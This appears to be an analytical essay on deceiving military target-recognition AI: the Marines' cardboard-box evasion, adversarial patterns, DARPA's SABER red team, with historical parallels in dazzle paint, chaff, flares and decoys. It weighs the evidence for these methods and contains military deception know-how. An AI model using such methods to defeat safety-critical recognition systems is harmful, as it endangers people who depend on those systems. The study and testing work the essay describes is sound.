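In a smaller study from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra changed the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic models of two military vehicles, the M2 Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier, and photographed them with a smartphone. The changes degraded a neural network's performance. Yu and Chopra describe the work as an "initial foray". From one metre away, such a model appears the same size as a real vehicle at 35 metres, which is far closer than most military sensors would be. The models also raise no dust and have no hot engines. The study is useful evidence that visible physical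 changes can affect a classifier, but weak evidence about what would happen in the field.

### Failures that nobody planned

Recognisers can also fail badly on real sensor data when nobody is trying to fool them. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received sensor data showing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor showing several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy in the new conditions was about 25 per cent.

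The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's confidence score, not a measured accuracy. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Sending only low-confidence reports to a person for review would probably have let most of these errors through.

Simpson's account is first-hand and on the record, but the article omits the number of images and whether the program missed missiles, mislabelled them or reported missiles that weren't there. The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, although people sometimes attribute the failure to the angle alone. The size of the drop is plausible, since one of the radar networks that Rainey and colleagues tested did about as badly from an unfamiliar angle.

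The case also shows how an opponent could guess wrongly about a training gap. According to the article, armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little from other viewpoints. An opponent who knew this might have expected the program to do well on images taken from directly overhead, but it failed on those. Developers may train a program on only a small part of the imagery that the armed forces hold.

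Investigators documented a civilian failure far more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues recount the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it had too little history to predict that the pedestrian's path would cross the car's.

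Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a case that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for another. This complicates their argument that using several sensors protects against deception. Combining sensors may protect less against training gaps than against adversarial perturbations, because a pattern computed to fool a camera does not affect a radar, but an object missing from the training data for one sensor may be missing for all of them.

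### The Marines and the robot

The closest public match to someone deliberately exploiting a training gap is a story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official who had managed Squad X, a programme to equip infantry squads with AI and autonomous systems. Task & Purpose (*Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*) and Business Insider retold it before the book came out.

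For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a camera-equipped robot so that its developers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and the Marines tried to reach it and touch it without being detected. Root told Scharre that the robot didn't detect any of the eight. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two others hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

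Root was well placed to know what happened. DARPA (2019) named Root as the Squad X programme manager in its account of a field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, though it's unclear whether the game took place there. But Root is the only source for the story. Both news reports took it from Scharre's book, so they don't independently corroborate it.

The account also describes a game rather than an experiment. The published versions give no detection rate for Marines who walked up to the robot without a trick that day, so readers can't confirm that the system was working. They also omit the false-alarm rate, the confidence threshold and the number of attempts. Eight approaches is a small sample. Even if they were independent, a system that detected such approaches 31 per cent of the time would miss all eight in about one game in 20. They weren't fully independent, because two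 Marines shared a box and two others used the same trick.

The tricks also tested different things. A somersaulting Marine is still a visible person, but in a posture that the training data probably lacked, which is a clear case of covariate shift. The box hid the people inside it, so a detector that looked only for visible people had little to find. A human guard would probably have noticed a box moving across a traffic circle, but only by knowing that boxes don't normally move by themselves. The branches fall between these two cases, depending on how much of the Marine they covered.

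Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023. The system had learned from one squad over six days, and a detector trained on much broader data might well recognise a somersaulting person. But Scharre also expected that algorithms would always handle some unusual cases badly, and that military opponents would keep looking for those cases.

### Why the patterns failed and the box worked

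RAND's scepticism and the Marines' success are compatible because they concern different kinds of deception. RAND tested patterns computed from a model, while the Marines changed how they looked and moved. Zhang and colleagues had argued that simpler methods would often work better, and the Marines' result, if accurate, supports that conclusion.

The two attackers also knew nearly opposite things. RAND's attacker had a complete copy of the model. The Marines apparently had no access to the internal workings of the model they faced, but they knew exactly what its training data contained because they were in it. A real opponent would have to guess. The Marines' success fits Brian Sadler's warning that someone who knows the data can find ways to fool the system. RAND's laboratory test of attacker knowledge didn't cover this use of training data.

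A box's outline should also remain visible at distances where a camera can no longer make out the detail of a printed pattern, although no published trial has compared the two with the same sensor.

The Marines' success may not carry over to vehicles. Root told Scharre that "A tank looks like a tank, even when it's moving", whereas a person looks different when standing, walking or carrying a weapon. People can adopt many postures that the system would not have learned from six days of walking, but a tank has far fewer. RAND's Jeep is further reason for caution, because models that had no class for it still located it in most frames. Crews can change a vehicle's surface more easily than its shape. Russian forces did this with striped trucks, which Todd Humphreys described as "out of distribution" in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026).

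The trials provide stronger evidence that computed patterns fail at long range than that plain changes of appearance work reliably. Two teams that published their methods found that computed patterns lost most or all of their effect on real vehicles. The evidence for plain changes comes from a single game against a narrowly trained system.

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme should produce better evidence. It will assemble a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to attack AI-controlled ground vehicles and drones in field exercises. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. AFCEA, a US defence technology association, reports that the plan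 starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months that include four exercises.

According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), SABER will also give its red team different amounts of information about the system under test and measure the effect. The team will have to deal with colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and visible-light and thermal cameras on the drone. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract in May 2026 that includes field tests, so the full results may not arrive until 2028.

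## Dazzle paint, chaff and radar jamming, 1917 to 1945

Targeting in the two world wars relied on human assumptions rather than training data. Engineers designed radars on assumptions about what an echo meant, and submarine captains judged a ship's course by what they knew of how ships look. An opponent who worked out such an assumption could present something that broke it, much as an opponent today might present a vehicle missing from a system's training images. The parallel is loose, because an engineer could write down a radar's assumptions and replace one that had failed, whereas nobody can list everything a neural network has learned from its examples. Still, unlike laboratory tests and field trials, wartime records cover opponents who adapted to each other with lives at stake and counted their losses.

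### Painted ships

To hit a moving ship, a First World War submarine captain had to estimate its speed and heading through a periscope, then aim at where it would be when the torpedo arrived. Paint could not hide a ship as the light, weather and sea changed, so Britain and the United States painted ships in bold, clashing shapes, known as dazzle, to spoil these estimates. The British artist Norman Wilkinson, who usually gets the credit for the idea, wrote in July 1917 that the aim was to deceive the attacker about a ship's size and course. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, put the number of ships painted this way at 4,000 merchant ships and more than 400 warships.

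After the war, American officials celebrated a report that the enemy had sunk only 1 per cent of their painted ships. As Meese and Strong point out, nobody had compared this with losses among unpainted ships. A comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the convoys Britain introduced for merchant ships in 1917 could also have reduced sinkings, and the painted ships may have differed from the rest in speed, cargo or route. British officials found no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy.

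The earliest known experiment on dazzle paint with numerical results is in a 1919 bachelor's thesis by Leo Blodgett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Observers looked through a periscope at model ships in 12 dazzle designs, set against artificial skies and seas, and turned a dial to show each ship's heading. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60 degrees for the dazzle-painted ships, but almost none for ships painted plain grey or black.

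Meese and Strong re-examined Blodgett's tables. They found mistakes in the arithmetic, cases where observers had apparently mistaken the bow for the stern, and a plain-ship test so poorly described that they considered its results unreliable. They set aside 40 of the 288 entries. Blodgett had also averaged the size of the errors without regard to their direction, which concealed a second effect. Whatever its paint, a distant ship tends to look as if it is sailing more nearly parallel to the horizon than it is.

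Meese and Strong could separate the effect of the paint from the horizon effect because the two don't always act in the same direction. The dazzle designs made the bow seem to point further away from the viewer. This added to the horizon effect when the ship was approaching, for an average error of 31 degrees, and worked against it when the ship was departing, for an average error of 18 degrees. Half the sum of those figures, about 25 degrees, is the horizon effect, and half the difference, about 7 degrees, is the effect of the paint.

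They then compared dazzle with plain grey, a comparison missing from the wartime evidence. Sixteen people judged headings from photographs of Blodgett's models and from copies edited to make the ships plain grey. The horizon effect was 19 degrees in both cases, while the paint moved the average estimate by only 3 degrees. The photographs were taken from slightly higher than the periscope's viewpoint, which may have made headings easier to judge and so reduced the paint's effect.

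A simplified example shows why an error of 7 degrees might not save a ship. Suppose a ship 100 metres long travels at 5 metres a second, on a course 40 degrees off the line to the submarine, and the torpedo runs for a minute. In that time the ship moves 193 metres across the captain's line of sight. If the paint makes the angle look like 47 degrees, the captain aims about 27 metres too far ahead. The ship appears about 64 metres long from the submarine, so a torpedo meant for its middle still hits. The horizon effect's error of 25 degrees would move the aim by 79 metres and make the torpedo miss, but it would do the same for a plain grey ship.

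*Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two effects with computer displays. The horizon effect typically cancelled out the paint's potential benefit. Dazzle patterns also weakened the horizon effect, which could make a ship easier to hit. People with sailing experience were less affected by the horizon effect, so the paint influenced them more. Dazzle helped mainly fast and distant ships in simulated torpedo attacks, according to Abertay University's *Abertay and Aston academics reassess the effectiveness of warship camouflage*.

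These experiments don't settle what happened at sea. A submarine captain could watch a ship for longer and look up its true length in an identification book, which should have reduced both effects. Dazzle may also have made estimates more erratic without biasing them in one direction, which neither Blodgett nor Lovell and colleagues set out to measure. But the re-analysis shows how easily people can credit a countermeasure with errors the observer would have made anyway. The same caution applies to Russia's striped trucks in Ukraine, which revive dazzle for use against software.

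### False echoes

A radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes to find how far away an object is. In 1942, German air defences used Freya radars for early warning, Würzburg radars to direct guns, searchlights and fighters, and Lichtenstein radars to help night fighters find bombers. Operators could treat a strong echo from the sky as an aircraft, because little else up there reflected radio waves.

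Chaff, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel, broke that assumption. Aircraft dropped bundles of metallised paper strips, which fell slowly and produced a large, diffuse echo. The bombers' own echoes still reached the receiver, but operators could no longer pick them out. In the terms used for modern systems, the strips were spoofs, and in large numbers they achieved evasion for the bombers. The strips only had to resemble a bomber in the property that the radar measured.

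The idea of chaff required no secret knowledge, and researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan developed it independently. In 1937 the British researcher Gerald Touch suggested that wires hanging from balloons or parachutes might swamp a radar with false echoes. Using chaff against a particular radar required some knowledge of its wavelength, because the strips had to suit it.

### Finding out how German radar worked

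In February 1942 British paratroops raided a German radar site at Bruneval, on the French coast, and brought home parts of its Würzburg radar. From those parts and later reconnaissance, British scientists learned that German radars used at most three frequency bands. A few types of jammer, which drown out radar echoes with their own radio transmissions, could therefore cover the whole network. The Allies fitted aircraft with Mandrel to jam Freya radars and Carpet to jam Würzburg radars.

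The radar in night fighters was harder to investigate. British intelligence suspected it existed but needed its frequency to plan countermeasures. According to the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, part of an official history, specially equipped aircraft first flew alone to attract the fighters, but the Germans guessed their purpose and stayed away. On the night of 3 December 1942, a Wellington bomber flew with other bombers almost to Frankfurt, then turned off to look like a straggler. A night fighter attacked it, and the crew identified the radar's transmissions and radioed the details home. Four of the six crew were wounded before the pilot reached England and ditched in the Channel.

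The radar turned out to use the same range of frequencies as Würzburg, so one countermeasure could affect both. The discovery also let the British build Boozer, a receiver that warned a crew when a German radar was tracking their aircraft. Boozer could sound continuously where radar directed the guns, which made it useless there. In May 1943 the British obtained a complete German night fighter with its radar fitted.

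An opponent of a modern recognition system would have a harder job than a wartime radar jammer. A radar reveals its frequency whenever it transmits, so anyone with a suitable receiver can measure it. A camera only collects light, so an opponent can't learn what the classifier was trained on by intercepting a signal from the camera.

### Sixteen months of waiting

The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942 and then withdrew their permission. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), traces the reversal to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Cherwell had pointed out that Window would affect night-fighter radar as well as gun-aiming radar. If the Germans copied it, British night fighters might fail to find German bombers.

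German commanders held chaff back for the same reason. *Düppel considerations*, which summarises a wartime German timetable, lists official discussions of the threat from 1942 at the latest. For more than a year, then, each side had a weapon against the other's radar but feared that using it would teach the other side to do the same. German radar performed well over Germany during that time, but this was no evidence of how it would perform against Window.

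Secrecy was a weak reason to delay using Window. Gossip about it in the RAF was common enough to inspire a newspaper cartoon, and officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 British intelligence judged it certain that the Germans understood the principle.

The better argument depended on the balance of forces, because if both sides used Window, the side facing more bombers would suffer more. By 1943 that was plainly Germany. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that between April and mid-July Window might have saved 230 British bombers, while German use of it might have saved 16 German ones. Delays continued that year. At a meeting in April, officials learned that factories were making too little Window and making it in the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed its use until after the invasion of Sicily. In July the minister in charge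 of civil defence still worried about German retaliation, and Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision to go ahead.

German bombers started dropping chaff over Britain that October, about eleven weeks after its first use over Germany, and used it again in raids on London in early 1944. There were too few bombers for the chaff to make much difference. Webster and Frankland conclude that Germany made little effective use of chaff against England or in the Mediterranean, although other accounts say that it deceived Allied radar during the raid on Bari, in Italy, in December 1943. British officials had correctly predicted that Germany would copy Window, but had overestimated the harm it would do.

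### Losses over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and their crews dropped chaff, code-named Window, as they approached. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, anti-aircraft fire was badly hampered, and intercepted radio conversations revealed confusion among German controllers and pilots. Twelve bombers, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return. Major raids in June had lost an average of 5.4 per cent of their bombers, according to the Government of Canada, and at that rate the attack would have lost about 43.

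Bomber Command attacked Hamburg in force three more times over the next nine nights. Webster and Frankland compare these raids with five attacks on Essen earlier in the year, before Window:

| Attack | Bombers missing, Essen (per cent) | Bombers missing, Hamburg (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Second | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Third | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 4.3 | – |
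| All | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Across the four Hamburg raids, 86 bombers were missing from 3,095 sorties. At the Essen loss rate, about 139 would have been missing. Webster and Frankland warn against reading too much into the comparison, because the raids took place at different times of year and Essen was notoriously well defended. They think it is impossible to say exactly how many aircraft Window saved, but they have no doubt the number was considerable.

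The rise in losses from 1.5 to 4 per cent is also hard to interpret. It was partly due to the Germans adapting to Window, but losses usually rose when bombers returned to the same city, because the Germans could concentrate their defences there. The fourth attack also ran into violent thunderstorms, and about half the crews did not claim to have reached the target.

The closest comparison group is the Mosquitoes, fast light bombers that often flew separate missions. They flew too far apart to be protected by a cloud of Window, and their casualties rose after July 1943 while those of the heavy bombers fell. This is some evidence, though not strong, that Window protected the heavy bombers and that the German defences had not simply become weaker. The Mosquitoes had different tasks, and their later casualty rate is based on 13 aircraft lost and 69 damaged in 819 sorties.

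Over a longer period the gain was smaller than the planners had hoped. In March 1943 the Air Staff had estimated that Window would save at least 35 per cent of the bombers that the enemy was then shooting down. Webster and Frankland criticise this estimate for assuming that radar-directed fighters and guns would achieve nothing once Window appeared. In the 33 major raids on Germany from 24 July to mid-November, 4.1 per cent of bombers were missing, only 13 per cent below the rate of 4.7 per cent in the Battle of the Ruhr, which ended in July. The real saving was probably larger, because losses had been rising before July and the later raids generally flew deeper into Germany, which gave the night fighters more time. However, many of the later targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr.

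Window's effects on the ground were much larger. Low losses let Bomber Command keep returning to one city until the city was devastated. According to the Government of Canada, bombing killed 9,100 civilians in June 1943 and 45,000 in July.

### The German replies

The first German response to Window needed no new equipment. Ground controllers had used radar to guide a fighter towards a particular bomber. By the second Hamburg raid, three nights after the first, they were broadcasting a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and pilots searched for targets by eye. Webster and Frankland think fighters probably made nearly a hundred interceptions during the third raid.

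Germany could change so quickly partly because it was already testing an alternative. Major Hajo Herrmann was experimenting with single-engined fighters that carried no radar, whose pilots looked for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights. Herrmann first shot down a bomber this way on the night of 3 July, three weeks before Hamburg. After Window, the Luftwaffe adopted the method, called Wild Boar, on a large scale, and crews trained to use radar joined in. One radar operator, quoted in the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, said of a night over Berlin that "Radar had nothing to do with our success".

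The RAF lost 125 aircraft in 1,669 sorties, or 7.5 per cent, during three raids on Berlin between 23 August and 4 September. Window still gave some protection, since stragglers outside it suffered most. The type of aircraft also mattered. In the second raid, 17 of the 47 bombers lost were Stirlings, an ageing type poorly suited to long flights over Germany.

The military-history site Weapons and Warfare gives loss rates for major raids on Germany in four periods:

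| Period | Main German method | Bombers lost (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April to 25 July 1943 | Radar-guided fighters, each in its own box of airspace | 4.9 |
| 24 July to 16 August 1943 | Confusion after Window | 2.9 (misprinted as 29) |
| 17 August to 31 December 1943 | Wild Boar | 4.6 |
| 1 January to 31 March 1944 | Tame Boar, in which fighters joined the bomber stream | 5.5 |

The sharp drop in losses lasted less than four weeks, and by early 1944 the loss rate was higher than before Window. According to an RAF journal, Window set off an overhaul of the German defences. The box system could send only a few fighters against a stream of hundreds of bombers, so losing it may have pushed the Luftwaffe towards better tactics. But targets, aircraft and the length of the nights changed too, and nobody can say what the losses would have been without Window.

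The table also shows little about the radars themselves, because Germany recovered its ability to shoot down bombers largely by relying less on the sensors that Window had jammed.

Engineers meanwhile tried to restore those sensors by using the Doppler shift, which the original designs had ignored. When an object approaches a radar, its echo returns at a slightly higher frequency. The increase is 2v/λ, where v is the object's speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. Würzburg used a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so a bomber approaching at 100 metres a second shifted the echo by about 370 cycles a second, while paper drifting at 10 metres a second shifted it by about 37. A filter that passed the larger shift and blocked the smaller one could separate the bomber's echo from the paper's.

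Several of a family of radar modifications code-named Laus, German for louse, worked on this principle. The Doppler shift depends only on motion towards or away from the radar, so an aircraft flying across the beam produced very little shift. Another device, Nürnberg, used the flicker that turning propellers add to an echo. Both methods relied on something that chaff did not imitate. These devices added a new measurement, whereas retraining, the usual modern reply to an object that fools a recogniser, adds new examples.

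Germany saw the threat of chaff early and had a promising idea for countering it before the Hamburg raids, but it had no working defence in service. According to *Düppel considerations*, the German air ministry called for immediate action against chaff in October 1942, and on 6 January 1943 a test station proposed investigating the Doppler technique. Engineers demonstrated a version for Würzburg on 10 August, just over two weeks after the first Hamburg raid, and an improved one on 11 September. Strict limits on any mention of chaff may have slowed the work. According to some accounts, every Würzburg was modified in July and August 1943, but this is hard to reconcile with the demonstration dates.

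GEPRIS Historisch's *Investigation into the fundamental possibilities of protecting ground radar installations*, an entry in a database of German research funding, records a project approved in 1943 to protect the Würzburg, Freya and Mannheim radars. Night fighters received a new radar, SN-2, which used a wavelength that the original chaff strips did not suit. Defense Media Network notes that SN-2 performed poorly at short range at first, so crews kept the older Lichtenstein radar for the final approach.

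The anti-aircraft guns seem to have recovered from Window more slowly than the fighters. Guns caused most of the damage to bombers that got home, and the share of bombers damaged fell from 11.5 per cent in the Battle of the Ruhr to 6.6 per cent in the raids from late July to mid-November 1943. Lighter gun defences at some of the later targets explain part of the fall, but Webster and Frankland also attribute it to Window. Gunners could not easily copy the fighter pilots' solution, because aiming at an aircraft thousands of metres up in the dark requires knowing its position accurately. Better radar modifications existed by the end of the war, but few reached the gun sites. By January 1945, Germany had ordered 1,000 sets of the version that historians consider the best answer to Window, but had only 40 to 50 in use.

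## Decoys against missiles and air forces since the 1950s

Chaff worked because German radar operators expected a strong echo from the sky to be an aircraft. Designers of later decoys also worked out what a sensor or analyst took as the sign of a target, then produced that sign without the target. How long such a decoy keeps working depends on what else the other side can observe.

### Flares and heat-seeking missiles

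Heat-seeking missiles steer by an infrared sensor called a seeker. The seeker in the early Sidewinder, an American missile that entered service in 1956, had a single detector and formed no picture. A patterned disc spun in front of the detector and chopped the incoming heat into pulses, whose timing showed the direction of the source. A cold sky contains few things as hot as a jet engine, so the designers could treat the strongest heat in view as the target, although early missiles sometimes steered toward the sun instead.

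An aircraft drops flares to give a heat-seeking missile a brighter source of heat. While both the aircraft and a flare are in view, the seeker steers towards a point between them, weighted by brightness. If the flare is four times as bright as the engine, that point lies four-fifths of the way from the engine to the flare. As the two move apart, the aircraft leaves the seeker's narrow field of view and the missile follows the flare alone. Because the seeker measures only heat, it cannot tell a flare from an aircraft as a person could.

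Some later seekers compared heat at two wavelengths, because flares generally burn hotter than engine parts, and a hotter object gives off a larger share of its heat at short wavelengths. Suppose a seeker measures 10 units from an engine in the short band and 20 in the long band, and 100 and 50 from a flare. The ratio of short to long is 0.5 for the engine and 2 for the flare, so a seeker that rejects any ratio above 1 ignores the flare, even though the flare is five times as bright overall.

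Other seekers used timing and motion to tell flares from aircraft. A flare brightens abruptly when it ignites, and air resistance slows it quickly once it leaves the aircraft. The most modern seekers form an image and can also use shape, although a distant aircraft covers too few pixels for its shape to help much.

Each new measurement made existing flares less effective, so flare makers built ones that more closely matched an engine's colour or an aircraft's motion. A flare that has to match several features at once is harder to build than one that only has to be bright. The extra tests can also make the missile miss, because a real aircraft brightens abruptly when its pilot switches on the afterburner, and a seeker that rejects every sudden increase in brightness will sometimes reject its target.

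Engineers can also fit these rejection rules too closely to the flares they have. John Manclark, who commanded the secret US Air Force squadron that flew Soviet-built fighters in the 1980s, recalled tests of a Sidewinder version designed to reject flares. It ignored American flares but went for Soviet ones, which burned differently. The Air Force could discover the fault only because it had obtained some Soviet flares. Manclark's account is one officer's recollection, not a published test, but it resembles Li, Lu and colleagues' finding that tuning novelty detectors on one set of unfamiliar images made them worse on others.

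### The Scud hunt

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many from mobile launchers. A launcher could be five miles from its firing point within ten minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, which left aircraft with 78 square miles to search. The magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 allied sorties against Scud targets of all kinds. Iraq launched 88 missiles, so the allies flew about 28 sorties for each one. The official history, quoted in secretaryrofdefenserock's *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, called the effort the "most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign".

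Time reported that American commanders announced that aircraft had knocked out 30 fixed and 16 mobile launchers, while Iraq said it had lost none to air attack. Aircrews had reported striking about 100 mobile launchers, but UN inspectors later found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any. A US Department of Defense paper, citing the official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), concludes that most, and possibly all, of these strikes involved decoys, other vehicles or objects with Scud-like signatures.

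The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), later released with many deletions, attributes the false targets both to decoys and to Iraq's habit of operating launchers in areas full of other vehicles. Images and gun-camera film showed that many reported kills were of vehicles that only looked like launchers. The released text doesn't give the number of errors from each cause, so readers can't use it to judge how well the decoys worked.

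The hunt may still have reduced the number of missiles fired. Launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day in the remaining 33, and the Pentagon credited air attacks. Crews who fear aircraft may hide for longer and fire less often, even if the aircraft never hit a launcher. The Defense Intelligence Agency compared the launch rate with that of Iraq's missile attacks on Iranian cities in 1988 and thought the air effort might have contributed to the fall, but did not consider the comparison conclusive because Iraq had different aims in the two wars.

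### Tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to end Serbian attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Afterwards General Henry Shelton, the top US military officer, announced that aircraft had destroyed around 120 tanks, about 220 armoured carriers and up to 450 artillery and mortar pieces, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*.

Early visitors found far less wreckage than that. The Times (1999) reported that peacekeepers had found three damaged T-55 tanks and, in one source's words, "a huge number of dummy tanks and artillery". Serbian forces had told the peacekeepers that NATO hit 13 of their roughly 300 tanks, while the Serbian commander, General Pavkovic, said seven. A reporter for The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* drove 400 miles through heavily bombed areas, saw a handful of wrecked or abandoned trucks and a jeep, and could not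 dispute Pavkovic's figure.

NATO then sent a team to investigate and in September 1999 published revised totals of 93 tanks, 153 armoured carriers and 389 artillery and mortar pieces. But in May 2000 Newsweek reported much lower figures from what it called a suppressed US Air Force report. According to The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*, investigators spent weeks searching the province on foot and by helicopter and could verify the destruction of only 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces. They found evidence for 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had treated as confirmed.

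| Target | Air forces' claims | Confirmed on the ground | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Scud launchers, 1991 | About 100 struck (aircrews); 16 destroyed (commanders) | No hard evidence of any | None (Iraq) |
| Tanks, 1999 | About 120 | 14 | 93 (NATO's revised total); 7 or 13 (Serbian forces) |
| Armoured carriers, 1999 | About 220 | 18 | 153 (NATO's revised total); 3 (Serbian forces) |
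| Artillery and mortars, 1999 | Up to 450 | 20 | 389 (NATO's revised total) |

The Air Force denied suppressing anything. General John Corley, who led the analysis, knew of no suppressed report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*. The magazine's *True Blue* (2000) explains that Newsweek had obtained a working draft from the part of the team assigned to examine the equipment it could find in Kosovo. NATO's higher totals also drew on cockpit video, aerial images and witnesses.

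### Why the counts disagree

The 14 tanks are best read as a minimum. Corley argued that armies routinely clear a battlefield, and The Independent reported NATO's explanation that Serbian forces could move freely under cloud and remove damaged equipment for repair or spares. This is plausible, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had described the same difficulty in Iraq, where crews could quickly move or hide a damaged launcher. But this explanation would fit any number of missing wrecks, so it doesn't show that NATO's total was right.

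The Serbian figures look too low because investigators verified 14 destroyed tanks, one more than the higher Serbian count. Serbian commanders also had as much reason to understate their losses as NATO had to overstate them.

There are also reasons to doubt NATO's revised total of 93 tanks hit. Pilots claimed 181 hits on tanks. According to a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, one military staff judged 124 of these plausible and another judged 110, and the aircraft had used 956 munitions against these targets, only 40 of them precision-guided. Even if every guided weapon had hit a different tank, the other 916 munitions would have had to hit at least 53 more. That is possible but seems unlikely, given how inaccurate those bombs were. The investigators themselves thought that crews had probably misidentified some of the military vehicles they hit, and many civilian ones.

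Decoys may explain less of the gap than their reputation suggests. NATO found that nine of the 181 claimed tank hits, about 5 per cent, had struck decoys, and it could not confirm another 60. If all 60 had also been decoys, the share would be 38 per cent. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) reported that decoys multiplied as the war went on, but nobody has published a reliable count of the bombs they attracted. Height, cloud and double counting could produce the same inflated claims without any decoys.

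In both wars the decoys deceived human aircrews, who were looking through a canopy or at a display, and human analysts, who were studying images. No learned model made these mistakes, and the figures don't show how often one would. A person can consider context that a classifier of small image patches never receives, such as whether a tank has left tracks in a field. But the crews had only seconds to decide, often from 15,000 feet.

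The deceiver also benefits from confusion after an attack. An air force that believes it has destroyed 120 tanks may stop looking for the ones that remain. Analysts who can't tell which strikes hit decoys can't learn from their mistakes until they inspect the sites on the ground, which in Kosovo was after the war.

### Warheads and decoys in space

The longest dispute about decoys concerns intercontinental ballistic missiles. A warhead launched from North Korea at the United States would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the rocket's last stage, debris and perhaps decoys. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 44 interceptors, each carrying a "kill vehicle" that tries to collide with the warhead. The system must first identify the warhead among the other objects, a task engineers call discrimination.

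In the atmosphere, drag can help a defence tell a light decoy from a warhead. An object's deceleration from drag equals the drag force divided by its mass, so a decoy with the shape of a warhead and a hundredth of its mass slows a hundred times as sharply. Space has no air, so the two travel together, and the defence loses the most direct evidence of their difference in mass.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000), a study with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the critics' case while the system was still in development. It assumed the defence would have every sensor and interceptor planned for 2010 or later. It examined three countermeasures that it judged any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also build, and concluded that the system would fail even against a limited attack. The contributors, all physicists or engineers,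 used only public information but did not believe secret data would change the result significantly.

Twenty-five years later, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reached much the same conclusion about North Korean missiles. It describes two opposite kinds of deception. An attacker can make decoys resemble the warhead, which is spoofing in the usual sense, or change how the warhead looks so that it no longer matches what the defence expects and is hard to pick out from a varied group of objects. The second kind combines spoofing with evasion.

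Firing more interceptors helps only if the defence knows where to aim. If each interceptor had an independent 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, four fired at the same object would destroy it 94 per cent of the time. But if ten objects look equally likely to be the warhead, and all four interceptors go after the same one, the chance of destroying the warhead is about 9 per cent. The American Physical Society expects the defence to fire four or five interceptors at each object it can't rule out. At that rate, 44 interceptors would cover between eight and eleven objects.

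### What the tests showed

Of 20 intercept tests between 1999 and the study's publication, 11 succeeded. The American Physical Society objects that even the successes reveal little about whether an interceptor can tell a target from a decoy. When tests included decoys, the designers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) found that no test in that period included realistic decoys. These tests resemble Inkawhich's trials with random noise, in which a good score showed little about whether a detector could tell one armoured vehicle from another.

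The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disagrees. After an earlier edition of the physicists' study, a spokesman pointed to two tests since 2017 that the agency considered operationally realistic, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022). The targets carried countermeasures, and interceptors still identified and destroyed both warheads. Trey Obering, a former head of the agency, and the analyst Rebeccah Heinrichs also argued in The Daily Signal that recent tests had shown the kill vehicle could pick out a warhead amid decoys and debris.

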